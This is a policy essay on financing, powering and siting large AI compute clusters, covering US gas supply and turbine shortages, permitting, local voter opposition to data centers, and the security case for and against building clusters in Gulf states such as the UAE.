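A cluster for a national AGI project might not be meant to earn money. Its supporters could call it worth $100 billion if it gave the country a lead over China, even with no paying customers. They may be right, but without customers there is no market test of whether the cluster was too big, and neither of the 2024 calls includes another test.

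### The share falls of autumn 2026

Private capital depends on investor confidence, which fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On October 30, Nusca reported in *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (2026) that Amazon's spending was drawing more attention than its growth. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

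Chip stocks did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq had not recovered by December 4, when it closed slightly below its November 5 level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November 5 fall in tech stocks to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. The first two concern private funding. The third shows that private funding also depends on politics, because investors have to guess how the next Congress will affect a site's value.

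A fall in share prices does not directly stop a cluster from being built. Amazon pays its builders in cash, and Google has already signed its purchase commitments. Days before the worst of the falls, the large companies told investors they would spend considerably more in 2027. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter that began in late October also showed no sign of a slowdown, though it included many orders that customers had placed earlier.

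The fall would affect companies sooner if they needed new money. A lab worth $1 trillion that wanted to raise $50 billion would have to sell shares equal to 5% of its value. If its value fell by a quarter, it would have to sell 6.7%. The lab could afford that, but lenders usually become more cautious at the same time, and the large companies have less spare cash than they had a year ago.

The falls so far have been a mild test compared with the collapse after 2000, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. One month is also too soon for lower prices to affect construction, and the companies' spending plans for 2027 will be better evidence.

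If the four companies cut their spending by a quarter, the government would have to spend about $180 billion a year to make up the difference. That is about 0.6% of GDP, between the peak shares of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and it would only restore spending to its previous level.

But a bust would be the cheapest time for the government to enter the market. In 2026 its orders would mostly have pushed up prices or taken chips from American companies. With private buyers gone, the same money would add chips that nobody else was going to buy, and bankrupt owners might sell finished clusters for much less than they had cost. A buyer who paid $50 billion for the failed cluster in the example would break even. A plan to spend public money after a crash is therefore easier to defend than one that adds to a boom.

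### Control, secrecy and speed

Whoever pays for a cluster has some say in how it is used. Shareholders and lenders expect revenue, so a privately funded cluster has to serve customers. A lender whose loan is secured by OpenAI's monthly payments would object if the government took the chips for a secret training run. Outside investors may also want influence, which is one reason Aschenbrenner objects to Gulf money. If Congress paid for a dedicated cluster, the government could use all of it for training. Guarantees and tax credits give the government little say unless officials attach conditions, such as a right to buy computing time in an emergency.

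Private financing also makes secrecy harder. Publicly traded companies must report their spending every quarter, which is how Fitzgerald could add it up. Lenders want to know the site, the tenant and the completion date. Congress can appropriate money in secret, as it did for the Manhattan Project, but the whole US intelligence budget is only around $100 billion a year. An Apollo-sized program of $244 billion would be too large to hide in it. A smaller sum for guarding model weights or for classified research would be much easier to hide.

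Companies can move faster than the government as long as investors are willing to fund them. According to Fitzgerald, between January and July 2026 the four large companies raised their combined spending plans for the year from a little over $640 billion to at least $720 billion without needing a vote. The Genesis Mission took eight months to go from an executive order to its first list of projects, and the department then still had to negotiate the awards. After the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, officials took about two years to complete the first award to a chipmaker.

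Congress acted within weeks when Covid arrived, so a frightening enough event could make public money the faster route. But Covid relief consisted largely of payments that people could spend at once. A cluster needs chips, transformers and power plants, and manufacturers cannot deliver those to a government any sooner than to a private company.

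## Powering the clusters at home

A government with enough money and chips could still lack the electricity to run the chips. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that power was probably the biggest constraint on the supply of compute. He described a wait of about a year for GPUs and much longer for power, land and permits.

He reasoned that chipmakers could devote more of their output to AI, but that little spare electricity was available. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and buyers had already signed long contracts for most of the existing supply. Moving factory capacity from phones to AI also raises demand for power, since a phone's processor is idle most of the time and an AI chip runs almost constantly. By 2026 memory chips were scarce too, so power was no longer clearly the tighter limit.

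Getting power quickly is harder than paying for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, and electricity adds only about 5%. If a million of these chips waited a year for a grid connection, the owner would lose about $11 billion worth of their useful life. Paying triple the normal price for power would add about $4.5 billion over the full four years. Companies will therefore accept expensive electricity if it arrives sooner.

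### The gas calculation for 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner proposes powering the clusters with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day when he wrote. He estimates that this could generate just under 150 gigawatts with simple generators, or 250 gigawatts with combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make more electricity. By his estimate, a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could complete in less than a year.

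His own conversion rates give higher numbers. A new well produces about 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, so 1,200 wells would supply 12 billion cubic feet a day. That would be enough for 50 gigawatts with simple generators or 83 gigawatts with combined-cycle plants.

| For 100 gigawatts | His estimate | Simple generators | Combined-cycle plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas per day (billion cubic feet) | 12 (implied) | 24 | 14.4 |
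| New wells | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| Drilling time with 40 rigs | 10 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Replacement wells per month | 2 | 36 | 22 |
| Rigs needed for replacement | 1 | 12 | 7 |

The largest error is in the number of new wells needed to maintain supply. Each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet of gas over its lifetime, which a cluster burning 14.4 billion a day would use up in less than a day and a half. At that rate, the cluster would need about 22 new wells a month, and even that may be too few at first, because a shale well's output falls fastest when the well is new.

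Drillers could probably manage even the higher figures, since the Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, twice as many as in 2024. But the cluster would need 40 to 67% as much gas as the whole region was producing. A site near the wells would avoid long pipelines, and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy considers basins with poor access to markets, including these two, ripe for AI development.

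The $100 billion estimate for power plants is more out of date. Aschenbrenner assumed just under $1,000 per kilowatt. In 2025 the head of the utility NextEra put a new combined-cycle plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, which would make 100 gigawatts cost $240 billion. An off-grid site would also need spare turbines for when others were under repair. Power would still cost much less than the rest of a trillion-dollar cluster.

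### The queue for turbines

Aschenbrenner recognized that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling for gas, but he thought it doable, with combined-cycle plants taking about two years to build. In early 2025, IFP put the fastest build time at three years and cited a report that GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had sold out beyond 2030.

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of June (GE Vernova, 2026). By October it had 122 gigawatts and had begun selling delivery slots for 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). The company makes about 20 gigawatts a year and plans to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At that pace it would fill these orders and reservations around the middle of 2031.

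A 100-gigawatt cluster would need five years of GE Vernova's current turbine output. A buyer who joined the queue in late 2026 would get the turbines about two years after the cluster was supposed to be running.

Other manufacturers can help, but they are busy too. Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts in August and lead times of three years or more. Patel (2026) reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market. Developers can also use smaller turbines based on jet engines, which are easier to get but usually burn more gas for the same electricity.

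IFP suggested using the Defense Production Act to put turbines and transformers for AI ahead of other orders. Powering a project with 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 18.5 gigawatts, would take GE Vernova's entire output for 11 months. The project might get its power on time, but utilities around the world would wait longer for their orders. According to Ehsan, about 80% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities.

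Existing plants are another source. Berg and Ho propose to expand the sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition power from plants nearby. They assume planned capacity of 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene and 4.5 at Homer City. Raising either to their original estimate of 7.4 gigawatts would take only a small share of the state's generating capacity. Reaching 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% of the capacity in Texas or 29% in Pennsylvania. The government would need a new law, because the Defense Production Act no longer lets it requisition property.

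Keeping old coal plants open would provide power without new turbines. IFP counted 74 plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, due to close by the end of 2029. They are highly polluting. They are also scattered across the country, so they would suit a project that trained across many sites better than one that needed a single huge cluster.

### Permits, federal land and special compute zones

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects that they fund, approve or host on federal land. The Act does not forbid harmful projects, but the studies, and lawsuits over them, can take years. An agency can skip a full study by using a categorical exclusion, which exempts types of projects that it has already judged to have no significant environmental effect.

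Power lines often take longer to build than power plants. IFP reports that a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and that the country was adding about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013.

IFP proposes "special compute zones", where the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. The zones could be on federal land, at nuclear sites, beside retiring coal plants or in areas suitable for geothermal power. The government would help finance new power plants, make wider use of categorical exclusions and appoint one official to coordinate the agencies. In return, companies would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign spies. Companies in a race tend to underinvest in security, so IFP wants those that spend more on it to get power faster.

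Geothermal power is the plan's main long-term option. A set of three wells could produce 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would require 1,500 wells. The oil and gas industry has the rigs and workers to drill that many in five years, but nobody had yet shown that the newer geothermal methods work at that scale.

In January 2025 President Biden opened federal sites to AI data centers, on condition that they ran on clean energy. IFP objected that this ruled out gas, the quickest option, and did little to speed up permits. In July 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants that supply them. It directed agencies to create more categorical exclusions and to offer suitable federal land.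 The order was close to the permitting half of IFP's plan but did not require companies to improve their security in exchange.

The next day the Department of Energy named four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. The department had earlier set a goal of starting operations by the end of 2027.

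The clusters that dominated late 2026 were built on private land, outside this program: Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Stargate Abilene in Texas, New Carlisle in Indiana and Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia. A company that builds on private land without federal money can often avoid the national environmental review, but building on a federal site requires one unless an exclusion applies. Federal land is therefore most useful where local governments would otherwise block a project.

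### Ways around the grid

Many developers arrange their own power instead of waiting for a utility. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Amazon bought a data center campus beside a nuclear plant, and Microsoft agreed to pay above-market prices for 20 years of output from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island.

The Homer City project is the closest match to Aschenbrenner's Marcellus plan. Fortune (2025) reported that developers were converting an old coal plant there into a gas plant to supply a data center campus. At up to 4.5 gigawatts, it would be the largest gas plant in the country. EQT, the biggest Marcellus producer, agreed to provide the gas. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 22 plants of that size. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with seeing early that power would become the bottleneck and that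 companies would turn to on-site gas.

On-site plants are a financial risk because they could lose their main customer before recovering their cost. IFP notes that a gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, whereas AI chips last around four. The cluster's owner could move to a site with cheaper power when the chips need replacing.

The grid may also have more room than the companies' difficulties suggest, because utilities build enough plants for the few hottest and coldest days and leave many of them idle for much of the year. A Duke University study cited by the Center on Global Energy Policy found that the existing system could take almost 100 gigawatts of large new loads if they cut their yearly electricity use by about 0.5%, at the times of greatest strain. For a chip that costs $11,250 a year to own, losing 0.5% of its time would cost about $56. That is much better than waiting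 years for a new line, though the spare capacity is spread across the country and could not supply one giant cluster.

The workarounds have so far kept the largest sites growing. They have worked at about 1 gigawatt, but nobody has tried them at 10 gigawatts.

### Whether China could outbuild the United States

Aschenbrenner warns that China might outbuild the United States in power generation. He writes that China added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole US system contained, while American projects were held up in reviews.

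The gap has since widened.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | about 3,900 GW | about 1,300 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | over 500 GW | about 50 GW |
| Electricity a year | about 10,400 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
| Share a 100 GW cluster would use | 8% | 20% |

Capacity figures exaggerate China's advantage, since most of the capacity it added was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their full capacity. Electricity use is a fairer comparison, and China's grew by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, equal to 57 gigawatts running all year. At that rate, two years of ordinary growth would be more than enough to power Aschenbrenner's largest cluster.

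China also builds nuclear plants, which are among the hardest power plants to build, faster than the United States does. IFP notes that China completed 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019, while the Vogtle plant in Georgia came in seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

Despite all this, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, which is strong evidence that power has not decided the race so far. China has had more electricity than its advanced chips could use. The surplus does help it use less efficient chips, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. By IFP's figures, if a Chinese chip needed twice as much power for the same work, the total cost would rise by only about 5%. China's advantage in power would matter much more if it could buy or make enough chips.

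### Votes against data centers

Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made". He blamed climate pledges, permitting and utility regulation, and thought the country could still build quickly, "at least in red states". Neither he nor the commission's AGI recommendation addressed what would happen if nearby residents objected.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Williams (2026) reported in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that 40 went against the industry. Some measures blocked a particular project, and others banned or limited large data centers before anyone had proposed one.

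Republican areas also opposed data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes a bipartisan group in Ohio that backed restrictions in ten cities and villages and won every vote, several with more than 70%. In Texas, home of Stargate Abilene, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause.

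Electricity bills were a large part of the complaint. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists them alongside local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A data center can raise other customers' bills in two ways. Utilities may spread the cost of new plants and lines over everyone they serve, and extra demand raises the price of existing power. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. In its July 2024 auction, that price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, partly because of data centers, but also because old plants were closing and PJM had tightened its rules.

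On-site power avoids only some of these costs, because a company with its own gas plant still competes with utilities for turbines and fuel. GE Vernova's prices per kilowatt will be about 50% higher on 2026 orders than on 2025 orders, and utilities will try to recover the increase from their customers.

Local bans mostly move projects to another town, so 40 lost votes prevent fewer than 40 clusters. State officials have more power to slow the whole industry. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on electricity bills was a central issue. As Ruddock concedes, few statewide races are decided by one issue, and the new officials may settle for making data centers pay more of their own costs. That would do little to deter companies for which electricity is 5% of costs.

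Turbine makers do not expect a slowdown. In *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, Penrod (2026) reported that Siemens Energy executives thought the midterms were unlikely to reduce data center orders. The executives have an interest in saying so, but their customers are also committing money years ahead.

A national moratorium would be far more serious. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* describes a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in spring 2026 to halt construction of AI data centers. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that require the government to approve AI products before release, protect workers, and set economic and environmental standards for new sites. The bill faces the same risk of a presidential veto as Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

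Federal permitting reform does not address most of this opposition. Exemptions from environmental review do not change a town's zoning rules or a state's electricity rates. Building on federal land would avoid local zoning, but a project's gas pipelines and power lines would still have to cross other people's property. A national security purpose may not win residents over either. In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, residents are fighting a data center planned by the state university and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs.

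## The case against building the clusters in Gulf states

A developer that faces long waits for turbines and opposition from voters in the United States could build abroad instead. The Persian Gulf monarchies, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, offer natural gas, state investment funds and governments that can approve data centers without a public vote.

Aschenbrenner argued against building the clusters in Gulf states in June 2024, when such plans were still a rumor. He expected AGI to be trained and run on the clusters that companies were then planning, so he wanted them in the United States or in close democratic allies. In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced one of the world's largest AI campuses, in Abu Dhabi. In 2026, Iran attacked American-owned data centers in the region.

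### Theft, seizure and leverage

Aschenbrenner says a government hosting a cluster could help someone steal the weights, take over the site, or use the possibility of either as a threat.

A model's weights are easier to steal for someone who can get into the building. In a side-channel attack, a spy works out secret data from physical traces of a computation, such as a chip's power use or the radio waves it gives off. A host government can influence who builds the site, delivers equipment and cleans, so it has many ways to get a spy close enough for such an attack. Aschenbrenner fears that stolen weights could end up in China. Using Gulf sites only for inference would not remove the danger, because every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights.

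How much a Gulf site adds to the risk of model theft depends on how secure the weights would be in the United States. In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, whether the United States was on track to stop China from taking its best models. She said no. Wiblin replied that if China can steal a model wherever a company trains it, there is less reason to insist on training at home. There would still be a reason to keep most of the chips at home, because a thief needs a great deal of compute to run a stolen model at scale.

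Seizing a cluster would give the host state both the chips and the model weights. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to grow when the AGI race "gets hot". In ordinary times a seizure would not be worthwhile, because AI chips last about four years and the United States would refuse to supply replacements, spare parts or software, whereas a seized oil field can earn money for decades. A ruler who expected AGI within months might decide that this did not matter. The danger of seizure therefore depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's view that a few months of superintelligence could be decisive.

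If an American project relied on a Gulf cluster, the host could gain leverage without ever interfering with it. The host could ask for weapons, diplomatic support or access to the best models, and officials in Washington would know that it could disrupt the cluster if they refused. Aschenbrenner compares this with America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Arab producers cut off oil to the United States in 1973 over its support for Israel, and the price roughly quadrupled. A host's leverage would depend on how much the United States needed the site. A country with 1% of America's compute would have little leverage unless no other cluster could do the same work.

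### Foreign uranium and foreign bombs

Aschenbrenner is much less worried about foreign chip factories than about foreign AGI data centers. He compares the factories to uranium deposits abroad and the data centers to nuclear weapons that a country builds and stores abroad.

The owner of a foreign uranium mine can stop deliveries but cannot take back what it has already sold, and it would still need to enrich uranium and design a bomb to have a weapon. Similarly, a foreign factory can stop shipping chips but cannot switch off the ones already in Texas. A data center that runs AGI, however, contains the finished product rather than an ingredient. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should put its effort into data centers at home and rely more on Japan and South Korea for new chip factories, which have been slow and expensive for American builders.

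The comparison understates how much the chip factories matter. A bomb can last for decades without fresh uranium, but a cluster falls behind within a few years if an event such as a war over Taiwan cuts off its supply of new chips.

The other half of the analogy is also flawed, because the United States does store nuclear bombs abroad. It has kept them in Europe since the 1950s, including in Turkey, where the Turkish commander of the base that stores them was arrested after the failed coup of 2016. No host has ever taken one. American troops guard the bombs, and electronic locks make them hard for anyone else to use. This suggests that who has custody of a weapon can matter more than where it is. But custody of model weights is harder to check, because a copied file may go unnoticed in a way that a missing bomb would not.

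The newsletter Interconnected argued in May 2025 that if AI were really comparable to nuclear weapons, no government would sell the chips to other countries, so the Gulf deals showed that AI was an ordinary general-purpose technology. The deals are good evidence that the US government did not share Aschenbrenner's view at the time, but weak evidence about AI itself, because the government could have been wrong, and Aschenbrenner expected officials to understand AGI late.

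### Toner's objection about democracy

Toner's criticism of the UAE deal would hold even if the site were perfectly secure and the host never made a threat. She told 80,000 Hours that the UAE is a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families. The economy runs on migrant labor, some of it effectively forced. OpenAI still presented its data center there as a win for democracy, which Toner thought looked cynical.

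It is less clear how much a giant cluster would add to repression. Toner herself pointed out, when discussing China, that surveillance tools such as image and speech recognition do not need one. The rulers would gain more from the money, status and bargaining power that come with hosting a cluster.

Researchers at her center have been more hopeful. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* accepts that the Gulf partners are not democracies but argues that the partnerships could still project democratic values if they build transparency and accountability into the digital infrastructure. By contrast, Interconnected sees a "basically zero" chance that American chips will make the royal families less monarchical.

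Both could be right, since rules for a data center can affect how people use it without changing how the country is governed. But such rules are hard to enforce where the press cannot freely report violations.

Toner thinks the United States benefits when other countries use American AI, much as it benefits from the popularity of Hollywood films. But she thinks most foreign governments and companies need engineers who can fit a model into their existing systems. In her view, wanting American AI to spread is no reason to let other countries build world-class supercomputers.

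### The case for building in the Gulf

The fullest case for Gulf clusters is *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman 2025), published by the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Soliman proposes that the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) build a shared AI industry on American technology. He thinks they could install 5 to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm, supported the work, and Soliman also advises clients at a consultancy. These ties are relevant to his recommendation that Gulf investments be approved faster, though they don't make him wrong.

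His argument starts with energy. The six Gulf states hold 21.4% of the world's natural gas reserves and 32.6% of its crude oil, but they generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, roughly a sixth of what the United States generates. A 5-gigawatt campus running at full load would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, which is 6% of the Gulf's total and 1% of America's. Any energy advantage the Gulf has over the United States would therefore have to come from building new plants quickly and connecting a large site to them.

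The Gulf's cheap power saves relatively little, because electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost. The 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is expected to cost $30 billion, close to the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the similarly sized Stargate Abilene campus in Texas.

The argument from capital has become stronger since the deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, assumed in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* (2025) that large American companies could afford every advanced chip that factories could make. He wrote that Gulf money would matter much more if they could not. By late 2026 those companies had much less cash to spare. The Gulf has four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds, according to Soliman.

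Gulf investors can fund clusters built elsewhere. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is already a partner in Stargate's American sites. The availability of Gulf capital is therefore a reason to accept Gulf investors, but it supports building in the Gulf only if they insist on it.

Soliman argues that a Gulf equipped with American chips and software would become a third center of computing, after the United States and China, and would serve customers in Africa and South Asia who might otherwise buy from China. The Middle East Institute warns that if Washington turns the Gulf away for being undemocratic, it will leave "a vacuum that China will be quick to fill".

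Toner argued that China could not make enough chips in 2025 to offer the Gulf states the same deal as the United States. Mowshowitz added that every advanced chip China sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own companies, which were already short of them. Soliman largely agrees. He writes that China could not yet supply chips for gigawatt-scale sites abroad, and that the United States should tie the Gulf to American technology while this lasts.

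Soliman wants the United States to act quickly, before China catches up. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* draws the opposite conclusion from China's lag, arguing that Washington can drive a hard bargain because Beijing has no better offer. It also warns that if one American developer takes cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors will feel pressure to follow. The essay does not rule out a deal.

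The Gulf's ties to American technology may not last either. Interconnected calls the Gulf states a swing vote between the United States and China, and points out that a swing voter loses influence if it becomes loyal. A Gulf ruler would therefore want to keep the option of turning to China, even while buying American chips.

The main practical objection is that when chips are scarce, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American site does not get. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that defended the deal, considered access to Gulf electricity one of the deal's main benefits. That benefit would be decisive if chips in the United States were unused for lack of power. Otherwise, a Gulf cluster changes where the chips are and adds little to the total.

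### The agreement of May 2025

During a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump announced the UAE–US AI Campus, planned for 5 gigawatts on a 10-square-mile site. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

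If the whole campus were as efficient as Stargate Abilene, it would hold 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 5 gigawatts include cooling and other overhead. That is roughly three to four times as many as Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

The UAE was to receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American operators, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* explains that G42 would get far more compute than the Biden administration's rules would have allowed. The Trump administration had withdrawn those rules just before Trump's trip to the Gulf.

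The danger of seizure depends partly on how the chips are split between G42 and American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculated that a single Gulf company with more than a million H100-equivalents by 2027 might be able to build the world's largest training cluster. It considered chips divided among several competitors less worrying than the same number held by one state-backed firm. The threshold for building the largest cluster has since risen, because Colossus 2 already has more than a million H100-equivalents.

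The UAE accepted several conditions in return for the chips. Each reduces at least one of the dangers Aschenbrenner warns about, though none was designed as a response to him.

| Condition | Danger it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE prevents diversion of chips | Seizure, in the form of smuggling | The state could still take the whole site |
| The site meets US security standards and controls who can use the chips | Theft of weights, and remote use by China | Outsiders cannot judge standards that remain unpublished |
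| American companies operate about 80% of the chips | Theft and seizure | The land, power supply and police are Emirati |
| The UAE cuts its AI ties with China | Theft on China's behalf, and the threat to change sides | The UAE could restore the ties later |
| The UAE invests in American data centers | Leverage | Emirati investors gain influence over sites in the United States |

The condition about China stems from G42's history. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* reports concern in Washington over the company's past ties to Chinese firms and says Altman called such fears naive. The UAE also committed to controlled access and strict measures against diversion, according to the White House statement reported in The Cipher Brief.

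The US government also has some control because the Commerce Department must approve the exports, as Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted. If approvals come in stages, the UAE has a reason to behave well until the last shipment arrives. This is the best protection against seizure and leverage, but it works only as long as the UAE wants chips that it cannot buy elsewhere.

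Mowshowitz was most concerned about the security terms, which the governments had not published. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had suggested that an inspector could check for smuggling by visiting the data center and counting server racks. Mowshowitz objected that someone could replace the chips with dummies. More importantly, he thought China was more likely to gain access remotely, by using chips that never left the building. Counting racks would not detect that, or show whether anyone had copied a model's weights.

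He was also skeptical of the investment figures. The UAE promised about $200 billion of deals, but the total included aluminum, oil and aircraft, and it was unclear how much was new. A larger pledge of $1.4 trillion would take up most of the $1.9 trillion in the country's wealth funds. He thought the important part was a requirement that most of the UAE's data center investment take place in the United States. If the UAE honors it, the deal could increase the number of clusters there as well as in Abu Dhabi.

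Saudi Arabia's deal started smaller. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 chips to Humain, a state-backed company planning a 500-megawatt data center. That was too few chips to fill the site or train a frontier model.

### The Iranian strikes of 2026

In February 2026, before the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus was ready, the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Reuters reported the consequences for AI that September in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

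In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war.

Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again on July 21, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). CNN dates the first attack there to April 30, but Reuters dates it to March. The Iranian government said it hit the site because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Earlier in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google,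 Microsoft and Nvidia. The United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to the strikes.

Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September because of the damage, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Four people told Reuters that the single 10-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Builders would continue with the first gigawatt at the existing site, with some added protection. Reuters could not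 establish how close the new plan was to final, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress on the infrastructure, but did not mention a signed lease in the remarks Reuters quoted. A tenant without a lease can withdraw at little cost if the war gets worse, leaving the Emirati owner with the buildings.

OpenAI's relationship with the UAE has grown closer since then. In early November, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed agreements on energy and government services while seeking Gulf money for a funding round, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the round could raise $20 to $30 billion and that Gulf funds were discussing whether to take part.

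Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on December 8 that workers had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal use, and that the builders were preparing for the next phase.

### What the strikes mean for the siting argument

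The strikes do not confirm any of Aschenbrenner's three dangers. Iran attacked the data centers, and the UAE was a victim. There is no public evidence that a Gulf government has stolen weights, seized a site or threatened to do either. The war is therefore no reason to trust the UAE less as a host than in 2025.

Iran instead showed that an enemy of the United States might destroy a cluster because it is within easy reach, a danger missing from his argument. The danger still supports his conclusion that the clusters belong in America. Iran's drones can reach Bahrain but not Texas, and an attack on American soil would carry a much greater risk of massive retaliation.

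If exposure to attack is a reason to avoid building clusters in Abu Dhabi, it is also a reason to hesitate over some places that Aschenbrenner prefers. He would accept clusters in close democratic allies and wants more chip factories in South Korea and Japan. South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles, and Japan is within range of both North Korean and Chinese ones. Democratic government makes an ally less likely to seize a cluster, but it doesn't protect the cluster from missiles.

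The war also cast doubt on an argument for building in the Gulf. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), published on February 26, argued that the United States could benefit from Gulf compute without having to defend it as it had defended oil. According to the paper, attacks on individual data centers would be costly but would not put the Gulf out of the AI business, because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar were planning 8 to 10 gigawatts across many sites and operators could move work to another site.

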